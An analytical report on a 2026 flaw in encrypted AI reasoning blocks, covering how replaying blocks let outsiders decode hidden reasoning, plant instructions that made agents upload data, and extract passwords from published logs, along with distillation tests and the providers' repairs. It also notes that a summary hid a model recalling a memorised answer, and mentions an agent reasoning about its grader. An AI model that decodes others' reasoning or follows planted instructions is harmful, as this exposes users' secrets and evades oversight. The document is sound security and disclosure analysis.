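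The effects of a planted instruction are easier to see than the instruction itself. Panfilov and colleagues write that their first attack left no readable traces for a monitor to catch, but Sol's script was readable and contained the upload. A user who checked the script before running it could have found the upload, though probably not its cause. Each of Opus's uploads was an action that software monitoring the agent could have noticed. Illendula and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring over reading final answers, and give the example of an agent that suddenly opens a network connection while summarising a document. Blocking the agent from contacting unknown servers would have stopped Opus's uploads, whatever had prompted them.

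Deleting all the reasoning blocks before resuming a session removes the planted instruction, but also the model's earlier reasoning. If providers tie each block to its original session, a block from another session should fail the server's check before the model reads it.

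## What the recovered reasoning showed about model copying and reasoning summaries

Leaked passwords and planted instructions mainly hurt customers, but the providers had encrypted the reasoning largely because they feared competitors would train on it. Panfilov and colleagues estimated what it would have cost to collect traces for that purpose, and looked for signs that some open models had already learned from Claude or GPT. With the recovered text, outsiders could also compare a model's reasoning with the summary that customers see, which they can rarely do.

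### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

In distillation, one model (the student) usually learns to predict another model's text one token at a time. Training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where q is the question, tᵢ is the i-th token of the teacher's text and p is the probability that the student gave to that token. Every token is a small lesson in what to write next, so a long trace contains many more lessons than a short answer.

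Reasoning traces are also more useful to learn from than answers alone. In the factoring problem on Snyk's website, a student model that learns to produce the answer, 5,003, has learned one fact about one number. The trace shows how to try small primes in turn and recognise when to stop, which the student can apply to other numbers. A student might work out the procedure from enough questions and answers, but copying it is much easier.

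Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's answers alone still allows a good deal of imitation. Hiding the reasoning trace therefore makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

### Where the $720 comes from

At 12,000 tokens in and 12,000 out for each trace, decoding 10,000 traces with Claude Haiku 4.5 takes 120 million tokens in each direction. Haiku costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so the total is

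120 × $1 + 120 × $5 = $720.

The allowance is generous, since 12,000 tokens was the upper limit in the tests on programming problems. In another set of 90 maths and programming problems, the median trace from Claude Opus 4.8 was only about 1,100 tokens. If all 10,000 traces were that short, decoding them would cost about $66. Failed attempts would raise the cost, especially for OpenAI's blocks, which sometimes needed dozens of tries.

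Either sum is trivial for a company that trains large models. The value of the traces is less certain, because Panfilov and colleagues did not train a student model on them.

### Reconstructing reasoning without the trace

A competitor may not need the real traces. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers reconstructed plausible reasoning from what customers can already see. These researchers started with DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read. They trained a second model to write out R1's reasoning from only the question, the answer and a short summary. They then gave this second model 10,000 questions with GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, and it wrote detailed reasoning for each.

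The reconstructed reasoning need not match GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning to be useful for training another model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 71.2% on a set of 500 maths problems with no extra training, 68.4% after training on the answers alone, and 76.0% after training on the reconstructed reasoning. Collecting the 10,000 responses cost about $173.

On harder questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, training on the reconstructed reasoning raised the student model's score to 43.7%, from 27.6% when it trained on answers alone. But the student did equally well when it trained on R1's reasoning, which is free. R1 is about as good at these exams as GPT-5.4 mini, so copying GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning offered little extra benefit.

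A further test, with R1 as the target, gives a better idea of how much genuine traces help. The researchers trained the reconstructing model on a weaker model's reasoning. On the maths problems, the student scored 71.8% with reconstructed traces and 72.2% with R1's real ones. On the entrance exam, the scores were 36.3% and 43.7%. On this evidence, access to real traces gives a competitor an advantage on difficult problems, but keeping them secret protects a provider less than it might hope.

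### The Kimi-K3 test

Panfilov and colleagues also used the recovered traces to look for past copying, mainly in Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers can give an open-weight model a prefill, the first words of its reasoning, and let it continue from there. The team wanted to know whether a few of Claude's words would make Kimi-K3 write like Claude.

They took 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, half of them on science and mathematics. For each, they gave Kimi-K3 the first 1% of Opus 4.8's recovered trace, often only five to nine tokens. For a question about a medieval theologian's view of time, it was just "St. Bonaventure". Kimi-K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole visible answer.

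The researchers measured the similarity by counting the single words and two- and three-word phrases that an answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They took the closest match from batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers and averaged the four scores. They did the same with Inkling, another open-weight model, and then had Kimi-K3 and Inkling supply prefills to each other.

| Model answering | Source of the prefill and the comparison answer | Science and maths, without → with prefill | Other subjects, without → with prefill |
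|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi-K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi-K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

Only the two increases in the first row are statistically significant after correcting for the eight comparisons. Kimi-K3's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions.

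In an example about four photons in a ring of optical cavities, Opus's answer began with the heading "Setting Up the Problem". Kimi-K3 normally began with plain prose, but after the prefill it used the same heading and almost the same first sentence.

The exchange between Kimi-K3 and Inkling, meant to rule out that Kimi-K3 imitates any model whose words it receives, is a weaker control than it looks. On science and maths questions, Kimi-K3's ordinary answers already resembled Inkling's (0.337) more than its prefilled answers resembled Opus's (0.305), so a prefill from Inkling had less room to increase the resemblance. A model whose answers differed from Kimi-K3's as much as Opus's do would have been a better comparison. Inkling's failure to move towards Opus is stronger evidence, since its similarity to Opus also started low.

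The scores also depend heavily on the best match in a batch. They show that Kimi-K3 could write much more like Opus after the prefill, but they are weaker evidence of how it usually wrote.

### Changes in the reasoning itself

Another set of tests compared reasoning instead of answers. Six open models worked on 90 maths and programming problems after receiving the first four words of a trace from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, the older Kimi-K2.5 or their own earlier work. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the new reasoning from the recovered Opus and Sol traces by style. A score of 0.5 means a classifier is guessing, and 1.0 means it separates the two perfectly.

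The Opus prefill lowered the score against Opus from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi-K3 and from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Sol prefill lowered Kimi-K3's score against Sol from 0.97 to 0.93. So the prefills made the reasoning slightly more like its source, but the two remained easy to tell apart. The models mostly picked up mannerisms from Opus, such as variations on "let me think about". Even without a prefill, Kimi-K3 used some of the hedges Sol often uses, including "perhaps" and "likely".

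The length of the reasoning changed more. Kimi-K3's median fell from 5,700 tokens to 2,500 after four words from Opus. Four words contain no information about how long to think, so Kimi-K3 can't have copied the shorter length from them. However, four words from Kimi-K2.5 also cut the median to 3,500, so much of the effect isn't specific to Claude.

If Kimi-K3 had memorised Opus's traces, it should sometimes reproduce them word for word. The researchers calculated the probability p that it would write a given 16-token passage exactly. The chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is then

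1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Kimi-K3 would have needed around 10 billion attempts to reproduce a typical passage of Opus's reasoning, so there is no practical sign of memorisation. It would have needed about 400,000 attempts to reproduce a passage from Opus's visible answer after the 1% prefill, compared with more than 100 trillion for Inkling. If Kimi-K3 learned from Claude, these results would fit training on Claude's answers better than training on its hidden reasoning.

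### Other explanations for the resemblance

Panfilov and colleagues say that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". It covered few problems, their copies of the traces were imperfect, and they could not collect more because the providers had already blocked the method. Several outside companies ran the open models for them, and differences in how they did so could have affected the results.

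A model can acquire some of Claude's style innocently. People post Claude's answers on public websites and in public datasets, so a developer could train on them without sending a request to Anthropic. In the answer test, the researchers also ran Kimi-K3 at its low reasoning setting, where its normal reasoning was very terse, so an opening in full sentences may have switched it to a fuller style that happens to resemble Claude's.

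In most cases, a prefill of a few words had nearly as much effect as one of 16 words. This is consistent with such a switch, since it suggests that the prefill triggered a style the model already had rather than teaching it a new one. It doesn't show where the style came from. Repeating the test on two models that differ only in whether they were trained on Claude's output would show how much the result reveals about a model's training.

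In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint cybersecurity advisory that Moonshot had trained Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5; China's commerce ministry called such allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Kimi-K3 test can't settle this dispute because it used Opus 4.8, which is not among the models the agencies accuse Moonshot of copying, and it doesn't show how Moonshot might have obtained Claude's text.

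### What the summaries left out

Customers who ask for a summary get one about a fifth as long as the recovered reasoning. It has to omit most of the detail, and in one case it omitted something important.

The problem, from the 2025 AIME, asks for the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to the five corners of a pentagon. In the summary, Opus 4.8 appears to work methodically, using the law of cosines, noticing that two triangles have right angles and setting up coordinates. In the recovered text, Opus starts by calling this a known AIME problem and giving the correct answer, 60. It then works out some of the same triangles but keeps breaking off to try to remember the solution. At one point it dates the problem to 2019 and suggests 387 as the answer.

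Opus had probably seen the answer in training, since the problem had been public for more than a year, but someone who read only the summary would think it had calculated the answer. This matters to anyone who uses the AIME to judge a model's mathematical ability. The calculation may still have been a real check, since Opus had wavered between 60 and 387.

The omission seems to have been unusual. Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with 18 Opus traces that closely matched the original length. In 9 of the traces, Opus gave the answer before deriving it, and 8 of the 9 summaries preserved that order. In the ninth, they say, a single phrase makes the difference. Opus wrote that it would "verify by computing", which the summary replaced with "set up coordinates". But that summary still begins with the answer, 293, so a careful reader could tell that the answer came before the derivation.

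The eight matching summaries also make it unlikely that Haiku recognised those problems and added the answers itself while copying, but the pentagon example lacks this confirmation.

Other summaries had different errors. In the triangle problem where Opus first half-remembered a wrong value containing 225, the recovered text has a question mark after that value. The summary dropped the question mark and gave the area as 225, two sentences before giving the correct area. In a problem about pairing letters, GPT-5.6 Sol counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 and simplified the fraction to 128/693. The summary contains no mathematics, only remarks about presenting the steps clearly, which was the subject of the last few lines of the trace. The researchers think such errors are to be expected when a weaker model summarises a stronger one.

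### Hard-to-read reasoning from GPT models

Claude's recovered reasoning mostly reads like someone's working notes. GPT's is often much harder to follow. Panfilov and colleagues call such text widespread in GPT models but don't say how often it appears.

Some of the recovered reasoning is just compressed. In one published session, GPT-5.5 planned a website's buttons, menus and dialogs in short fragments, many beginning with "Need". A patient programmer could follow most of it.

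GPT-5's reasoning as it tries to repair a broken operating system is much harder to read. Sentences stop at stray quotation marks, and words such as "overshadow" and "marinade" appear with no apparent meaning. In between, GPT-5 does make progress on the problem. It suspects that two figures for the program's memory disagree, subtracts the starting address from one of them, finds that they match and drops the idea. Later it plans to tell the user that the program clears its memory incorrectly, but this diagnosis is a guess, as GPT-5 admits that "we still cannot identify code exactly causing" the fault.

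Copying may have added some of the noise, since OpenAI's blocks were the hardest to decode, but it probably didn't add all of it. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, written partly by OpenAI researchers, had described similar oddities. Kimi-K3's reasoning, which needed no decoder, also contains the phrase "We need need" found in GPT-5's recovered reasoning, so models evidently produce such stutters by themselves.

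OpenAI has said that it does not train its models' reasoning to please readers, which may have allowed the language to drift. Customers who see only a fluent summary would be unable to tell that the original was barely readable.

### Selected examples and oversight

One good example is enough to show that a summary can omit something its reader would want to know. So a company investigating why an agent deleted a file should not treat the summary as a complete record of the agent's reasons.

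The examples can't show how often this happens. The comparison of summaries covered 33 traces, all on competition maths problems for school students. The researchers chose striking passages of garbled reasoning from a much larger collection of published sessions. They could have found the same passages whether one trace in a thousand was garbled or half of them were.

They are also little evidence about providers' own monitoring, since a provider can read the original trace instead of relying on the summary. A monitoring program might also be able to interpret text that a human reader can't, though the paper doesn't test this.

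The recovered traces are valuable mainly because no provider selected them. On Snyk's website, Panfilov and colleagues show one trace where an agent reasons about the grader scoring its work, and another where a model reasons about its own alignment (how well its aims fit what people want from it). They believe theirs is the first fully independent report of such behaviour outside evaluations. Providers could draw traces at random to find out how common it is. They could also measure how much their summaries leave out by having reviewers list the important points in each of those traces and counting how many appear in the summary. Outsiders can no longer do this for these models.

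## How the providers answered the May and August reports

The providers blocked the August team's method within weeks of learning about it. In May, Green had told two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, that their servers accepted blocks from other sessions and accounts, but neither had agreed that this was a security flaw.

### Green's reports in May

Green reported both of his results, that reasoning blocks can be replayed and that the length of the reasoning leaks information, to the two companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. He had not tested Google's models and did not send Google a report.

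OpenAI said it could not reproduce what Green described. He then sent his scripts, "but too late", he wrote in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He didn't say what they were too late for, but OpenAI had presumably closed the report. Without the scripts, whoever checked the claim may have tested one of the cases in which OpenAI's servers did refuse blocks from other organisations, so OpenAI may have given a wrong answer in good faith.

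Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in side channels or replays, but that it might change its documentation to warn application developers to be more careful.

Green published his post on Friday 29 May and wrote that the project had started the week before, so the testing, the reports and both replies probably all fell within a week and a half. Researchers usually keep a flaw private while the company fixes it, but Green had no fix to wait for and took the two answers as permission to publish.

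Green called Anthropic's decision "fine", except for the company's trust in application developers. A warning helps only if developers read it and check what their users send. He also urged both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts. He couldn't say what harm would follow if they didn't, but thought it better to patch "holes before you see the water coming through them."

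In the August paper, Panfilov and colleagues write that, according to Green, "the providers" did not acknowledge any security implications, and Snyk's website repeats this. But Green attributed that view only to Anthropic. OpenAI had said in May only that it could not reproduce the report, which doesn't address whether the behaviour would matter if real, and nobody had asked Google.

### The May decision on what was known then

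Anthropic had a fair case for continuing to allow replays. Customers relied on reusing blocks to switch models mid-conversation, and Anthropic promised in its own guide that Claude's blocks would work across its API, Amazon's and Google's.

Stricter checks could also disrupt ordinary use, as OpenAI's organisation check already had. In February it broke conversations for LiteLLM's customers, and Kankute and colleagues rated the incident's severity as high for anyone spreading requests over several API keys. One existing workaround was to tie each user to a single account, but this would have limited each user at a company with three accounts to a third of the company's usage allowance. LiteLLM's first fix missed programs that receive responses piece by piece, including Codex, and these kept failing until a second fix on 3 March. Individual users had fewer options. In *Codex App*, a respondent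 told the user who had switched to an API key that the only way to continue was to delete the reasoning from the saved conversation by hand, but expected tool calls to fail next.

Green had also demonstrated little harm from replays, which left little evidence for a bug bounty programme that judges reports by demonstrated damage. The social security number that crossed accounts was one the model would repeat anyway, and the models mostly kept the secrets he had told them to keep. He did extract secrets through the length of the models' reasoning, but checking where blocks came from would not have prevented that.

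But Anthropic could investigate more directly than Green. Green could only guess at a block's contents from how a model behaved, while Anthropic had the key, so it could decrypt a test block, look for the secret, and then try to get each of its models to copy the text out. It was also better placed than any outsider to know which models had the weakest safeguards. Since the August team needed only one approach with Claude Haiku 4.5, an internal test like this would probably have found the problem in May.

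Green's result was a warning even without a stolen secret. Once anyone could send a block in any session they chose, only the model's refusal to repeat the text protected it, and companies that sell these models know that people regularly get around such refusals with prompts. A note in the documentation could not help, since a competitor collecting traces would ignore it.

Both companies could also have limited the reuse of blocks without giving up model switching, by checking which customer owned each block. OpenAI already had such a check in part of its system. Anthropic would have found it harder to add one, because it would have had to recognise the same customer on Amazon's and Google's platforms or stop supporting moves between them. A check in May would have kept strangers from decoding other people's logs, but it would not have stopped a competitor that used its own account.

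Anthropic was right that Green had not demonstrated a serious attack, but it went too far in seeing no security implications. Giving the repair a low priority would have been easier to defend. OpenAI's first answer is understandable, but once it had the scripts, even if they came late, it could easily check the claim.

It would be unfair to blame either company for missing everything that followed. In his post, Green warned about chat applications and about customers with zero data retention, but he didn't mention published agent logs, where the August team found other people's passwords.

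### What had changed by August

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues gave Microsoft, Hugging Face and the model providers full technical details of the method and preliminary findings from their scan of public logs. Microsoft and Hugging Face run the sites where people had posted these logs, so they could warn the logs' owners, though they could not repair the providers' servers.

The researchers do not give the date of this disclosure. They ran their tests in early July, and the attacks had stopped working by the time they published on 10 August, so the disclosure and the repair both happened within about five weeks.

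The August report to the providers was much stronger than Green's. Green had one number that had surfaced in another account, while the August team had recovered whole pages of reasoning and found real users' keys in public logs. The team also found that Google, which Green had left out, was affected.

OpenAI may have been working on the problem already, since it had noticed the separate extraction campaign against its models in the first week of July.

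All the model providers acknowledged the August report. On Snyk's website, Panfilov and colleagues describe the speed of the response as proof of how critical the flaw was. The speed is good evidence that the companies thought the flaw worth fixing, but it doesn't show which danger they were responding to. A provider would have had reason to move fast whether it was worried about leaked passwords, which mainly hurt customers, or copied reasoning, which hurts the provider.

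By then, the weakness had been public and unfixed for at most about ten weeks. Nobody has established whether thieves used it in that time. Other researchers besides the August team had probably found ways to exploit it, since many responded to the paper by reporting similar techniques.

### Evidence that the attacks stopped

The main evidence for the repair comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who had carried out the attacks. They write that after the providers acknowledged the report, "we were unable to launch the same attacks", and they credit this to changes the providers made in response. They are well placed to know and have little to gain from announcing that their own attack has stopped working.

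But their statement covers only the attacks they describe. On Snyk's website they say that providers have "largely" mitigated the vulnerability by checking blocks more strictly, for example by making a block valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. They do not say there which provider made which changes. An attack like this can fail because the server rejects the block, because the server accepts it but discards the contents, or because the decoder model has learned to refuse. Only the first two would also protect against someone who finds a better way to get the decoder model to comply. Repeating the July compatibility test, once from the original account and once from a different one, would help to show what each company had changed.

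There is little outside confirmation of a fix. On 11 August, Willison wrote that it "looks like this has now been fixed", but he relied on the researchers' statement and reported no test of his own. He introduced the news with "Sadly" because the recovered traces had given outsiders a rare view of how these models reason.

In his post, Willison printed the beginning of a block that GPT-5.6 Luna had just returned to him. Green had guessed that OpenAI's blocks were Fernet tokens, which begin with an encoded creation time. If Willison's block is one, it was created at 22:26 UTC on 11 August 2026, the date of the post. This match supports Green's guess much better than the few characters that users of OpenAI's forum had quoted from their blocks, and it suggests that OpenAI kept the old format after the repair.

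A few days later the security researcher Johann Rehberger used the August paper as the basis for a hands-on write-up on the blog Embrace The Red, according to Security Arsenal's *Encrypted LLM Reasoning Traces Can Be Recovered* (2026), dated 17 August. The present tense in that title is poor evidence that anyone could still recover traces by then, a week after Panfilov and colleagues had reported that their attacks no longer worked. The title may simply describe what the August paper had demonstrated.

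By the end of August, Schmalbach was describing customers of Chinese resellers who had to abandon their Codex conversations after changing channels, because OpenAI's server could not verify the encrypted content. One reseller published the error message. These customers were moving blocks between ChatGPT accounts, which an ownership check should prevent. But OpenAI had been refusing some blocks from other organisations since at least February, so the errors don't show that it had changed anything in August.

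The providers' developer documentation now describes limits on reuse, which is better evidence of a lasting change than a failed attack is. The limits are uneven. For example, Anthropic's check for altered conversation history applies only to some accounts and models.

After the August repair, OpenAI's protected reasoning could probably still be exposed in other ways. Xint's method of moving reasoning between models became known in October, and GPT-6 Astra often revealed protected reasoning in OpenAI's own tests. Checking where a block came from cannot stop a model from revealing the reasoning in a block that is still in its original conversation.

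## Tying a block to its user and conversation

To reject a genuine block that appears in the wrong place, a provider has to check where the block belongs. Panfilov and colleagues describe a way to do this in an appendix to the August paper. Suppose an agent in account 17 is debugging a program, and the fourth reasoning block of the session contains a database password.

### Adding the user

The first repair puts the account number into the associated data, A, so that block 4 fails its check if account 18 sends it. The server needs no record of past conversations. The repair stops a stranger who finds the session in a public log from reusing its blocks, and stops an attacker from planting a block made in one account in another user's session.

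The owner can still use block 4 in any other session of account 17, because the account number is the same in all of them.

The provider also has to decide what counts as one user. LiteLLM's customers lost conversations because OpenAI's check treated several accounts of the same company as separate users. Anthropic now ties some models' blocks to an account, but the blocks still work between linked accounts. It automatically links accounts that share a parent organisation on its own platform, on Amazon's or on Google's.

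### Adding the session and the previous block

The second repair uses a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing one character of the text changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same value. With Rₙ for the reasoning in block n, and ‖ for joining pieces of data together, the associated data for the next block is

Aₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H(Rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁).

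The salts are extra values mixed into the hash. The paper doesn't explain their purpose, but they are presumably secret. Encryption doesn't hide associated data, so without a secret salt, someone could guess a short piece of reasoning, hash it and see whether the guess was right.

When the customer sends block 4 back, the same request should contain block 3. The server decrypts block 3, hashes its reasoning, adds the user and session, and uses the result to check block 4. If the customer sends block 4 alone in a new session, or straight after block 2, the result differs and the check fails.

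But a customer can send all four blocks in their original order, under the original session number, and every check will pass. The checks have to allow this because honest customers continue their sessions the same way. An attacker's request differs only in the new message at the end, which asks the model to copy out its reasoning rather than continue with the next step.

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the attack takes much more effort with the chain, since the attacker now needs a whole session instead of one block. That is true for an attacker who has only a fragment of a long session. But a competitor can ask one question per session, so that the whole session is just one question and one block. A published log usually contains the whole session too, so in that case most of the protection comes from the account check.

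The session number adds less protection than it seems to. A stateless server doesn't remember sessions, so each request has to include the number, and the paper doesn't say what would stop a customer from sending an old one.

The formula also leaves out the visible messages, so a customer could keep the blocks in order and rewrite everything between them. The researchers also suggest a stricter version that hashes the exact prompt and the preceding conversation. Anthropic's current check is of this kind and covers the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and every earlier message. Anthropic says people had been editing the text before a block to get Claude to print its reasoning.

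### Branching, shortening and switching models

Honest customers also change their conversations, and tying each block to the complete transcript would interfere with that. A developer may return to block 2 and try a different fix, cut old messages from a session that has grown too long, or move to a cheaper model.

Branching is the easiest to allow, since two different blocks can both follow block 2. Shortening is harder because if the developer deletes blocks 1 to 3, the server no longer has the reasoning it needs to check block 4. Panfilov and colleagues therefore distinguish between guaranteeing that block 4 came after block 2 and guaranteeing that nothing is missing between them. Guaranteeing that nothing is missing takes a lot of computation, because removing one block means recomputing the hash for every later one. They propose to guarantee only the order in general, using a hash tree,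 or Merkle tree.

In a session of eight blocks, the server would hash each block, then hash the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any block changes the root. To show that block 5 is fifth, the customer needs the block and three other values: the hash of block 6, the combined hash of blocks 7 and 8, and the combined hash of blocks 1 to 4. The customer can therefore delete the first four blocks and keep their combined hash instead. For a session of 1,000 blocks, ten values would be enough.

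For each session, the provider would store only the root, or a few roots of smaller trees. That is very little data, but the API would no longer be strictly stateless. The paper doesn't specify who supplies the missing hashes or how the tree grows during a session.

A tree can't be used to verify the summary that usually replaces deleted messages. If the customer's program writes the summary, a dishonest customer can put anything in it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), customers can now have the API write the summary and return it as a signed block, and the reasoning in recent messages can stay valid after it. This makes the summarising process a target. Xint moved reasoning between OpenAI's models through such a process.

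The formula contains no model name, so it wouldn't have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from reading a block made by Opus 4.8. The researchers separately suggest that the API reject blocks from any other model. This would stop the attack, but honest customers would lose their reasoning whenever they switched models. Anthropic's own API takes a middle course, letting Claude Fable 5.2 read blocks from Opus 5.5 but not the reverse. If a customer switches from Fable to Opus, the API leaves out the blocks Opus can't read. They stay in the customer's copy of the conversation, so Fable can use them again if the customer switches back.

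This is a sensible compromise, because the August attack depended on taking a strong model's reasoning to a weaker one.

### Why a block cannot be valid only once

The proposal also says a server must never accept the same block twice, within one session or across several. That would prevent replays but also break most ordinary agent sessions.

In the flight example, the customer's program sends the first block twice, once after the lookup and again after the booking. Under the rule, the server would refuse it the second time and the task would fail. In a task with n requests, where each response contains one block, the program sends n(n − 1)/2 blocks, of which only n − 1 are different. With 20 requests, the program sends 190 blocks, and the server would refuse 171 of them.

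The providers ask customers to send blocks again. Google Cloud's rules for Gemini 3 already produce an error when a customer leaves out a required block, so under the proposal the customer would get an error either for leaving the block out or for sending it again.

The server would also have to keep a record of every block it had accepted, and a program that repeated a request after a dropped connection would lose its session. The rule could work if the server stored the conversation and customers sent only new messages, but then customers would have no reason to send blocks back.

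The paper also suggests, more practically, that providers could look for accounts that rapidly send the same block in many unrelated sessions. A legitimate program sends a block many times too, but nearly always after the same messages.

### Old blocks and retired keys

These checks can't protect blocks that are already public. If the provider computed block 4's tag without an account number or session, changing the server later won't add either one to the copy on GitHub. The server can either keep accepting old-format blocks from anyone or refuse them all.

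Panfilov and colleagues recommend refusing blocks made before the repair. Providers would retire every key they had used until then and reject any block that names a retired key. This would also break every honest customer's older saved sessions.

Retiring keys would disrupt years of saved work, with effects similar to those of a small incident on 23 January 2026. That day, blocks that customers moved between Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports a fix within hours, but warns that responses received from one platform during an eight-hour period might still cause errors on another.

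To soften this, the researchers propose a fixed period in which the server accepts both formats, and a service that reissues old blocks to customers who prove they own the original session. But strangers could also use old blocks during that period. And if an old block doesn't identify its owner, having the log doesn't prove ownership, because a thief would have it too. The provider would need its own records of who made each request, and it may not have them for customers with zero data retention.

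A simpler option would be to leave out old blocks and let the request go through, as Anthropic does when a model can't read a block. The model would lose its earlier reasoning, but the session could continue.

No provider is known to have retired its old keys. Anthropic's documentation suggests that it still accepts old blocks. When it introduced the account check in September, Anthropic said that blocks from earlier models were not affected, and its current guide says that every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and older models. It could have retired the keys from before a certain date, but it mentions no such date. As a narrower measure, on many newer models, Anthropic may ignore a block from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. This could hamper a distiller whose account Anthropic has banned, but it doesn't protect a developer in good standing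 who published a log by mistake.

Changing keys regularly would also reduce the chance that two blocks under the same key share a starting value. Green worried that the 12-byte starting values in Anthropic's blocks were too short. If the provider picks them at random, the chance of a repeat among n blocks under one key is roughly n²/2⁹⁷, or about 1 in 160,000 for a trillion blocks. Spreading the same blocks over ten keys cuts the total risk to a tenth. The August paper recommends that the server also check each value for repeats before issuing a block.

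### What the documentation says now

On Snyk's website, Panfilov and colleagues say that providers tied blocks to their conversation and model by hashing details of the session into them. Anthropic's documentation is detailed enough to compare with this account:

| What must match | Claude models whose blocks it covers | If it does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the block | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for all accounts; Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since 31 August 2026 | an error, unless the customer chooses to have the block left out |
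| The account, or a linked one | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | the API leaves the block out |
| The model, or another that may read its blocks | all, but every Claude model may read blocks from Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and older models | the API leaves the block out |

Anthropic says the account check helps keep leaked transcripts from exposing the reasoning inside them and makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. The August team demonstrated the risk from leaked transcripts using published logs. Anthropic applied the check on earlier messages to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. This also spared existing customers whose programs edit old messages.

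The table doesn't fit Snyk's description very well. The August team took blocks from Opus 4.8 and older Claude models and decoded them with Haiku 4.5, and none of these models is in the first two rows. Haiku 4.5 may still read Opus 4.8's blocks. Either Anthropic has undocumented checks on the older models, or something else stopped the attack, such as its classifiers for detecting distillation.

OpenAI and Google still have customers hold the encrypted reasoning and send it back. OpenAI's API reference, under *Input Items*, still lists encrypted reasoning among the fields a customer can request. Google tells customers in its Gemini API documentation to return each block exactly as they received it.

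### Keeping, discarding or guarding the reasoning

If the provider stored the reasoning on its own servers, the customer would receive only a random identifier. A published log would then contain nothing to decrypt, and a stranger who sent the identifier would fail an ownership check. The owner could still continue the stored session and ask the model to reveal its reasoning, perhaps after switching to a weaker model if the provider allowed it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they write that server-side storage would rule out replay and extraction attacks altogether.

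Storage costs money, complicates the API and conflicts with promises not to keep customers' data. The last objection no longer applies to Anthropic's newest Fable and Mythos models, for which the company requires 30 days of data retention. In November Anthropic also began testing a service that keeps the conversation on its servers, but only to make requests smaller and faster. A conversation expires five minutes after its last request, so the service can't replace a log that someone wants to resume a week later.

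Customers also lose control over their sessions. OpenAI doesn't supply encrypted blocks for responses it stores. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complains that, as a result, they can't move a conversation to another project or continue it after 30 days.

Discarding the reasoning after each answer would prevent attackers from stealing it from old turns or hiding instructions there. Some providers offer this, and modern Qwen models have a setting for it. But an agent's answer may involve dozens of tool calls, and the reasoning must be kept until the last one. Haiku 4.5 ignores reasoning from earlier turns, but that isn't enough because customers still receive the blocks and may publish them.

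Training models to refuse requests to copy out their reasoning is the only one of these repairs aimed at an attacker who replays a whole session. Several newer Claude models may refuse such requests under the category "reasoning_extraction". In September, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals in this category that come before any output, because it had measured few false positives, though it gave no figure. Refusal training doesn't help against a planted instruction, and it protects a block only if every model that can read the block has been trained this way.

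### The model has to read the block

A model has to read a block no matter how the provider protects it, so anyone who can get the model to repeat the block can learn its contents without the key. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can be at most "semi-hidden" unless every such attempt fails.

Context binding is still worth having because it limits who can ask about a block's contents, on which model and with which conversation. In the debugging session, a strict version would let only account 17 and its linked accounts ask about the password, which the owner of account 17 presumably knows already. The account check therefore solves most of the problem of leaked logs. It does much less against distillation, where the account owner is the attacker, so the provider depends on refusals, filters and watching for suspicious accounts, all of which can sometimes fail.

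*Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* makes a similar point about leaks through the length of reasoning, which no change to the encryption would fix.

### Whether to hide reasoning at all

Companies have a commercial reason to keep reasoning traces secret, since the traces are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors. Publishing them would hand competitors what the August attackers had to work to get. Secrecy offers only partial protection, because a competitor can train on answers or on reconstructed reasoning, but that may still be worth a lot to a company that leads its rivals by a few months.

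Safety is another reason to tie a block to its user and conversation. The researchers asked Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for car makers. The visible answer was harmless, but the decoded reasoning described weaknesses that thieves exploit. Hiding the trace lets a model consider such material without giving it to the user. This example is mild because the main weakness discussed was already notorious, but the same could happen with more dangerous subjects. Training models to keep their reasoning harmless would be a poor substitute, since it might teach them to hide what they are doing from the provider's monitors.

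Customers are responsible for data they cannot read. Anthropic tells customers who remove a secret from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the secret first appears. If a password appears in the third of 40 turns, the customer has to delete nearly all the reasoning, including many blocks that never mention the password. A customer who could read the blocks would know which ones to delete and might notice a planted instruction.

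A provider could send the trace as plain text with an authentication tag. Customers could then read the reasoning, but the server would reject any trace that had been altered.

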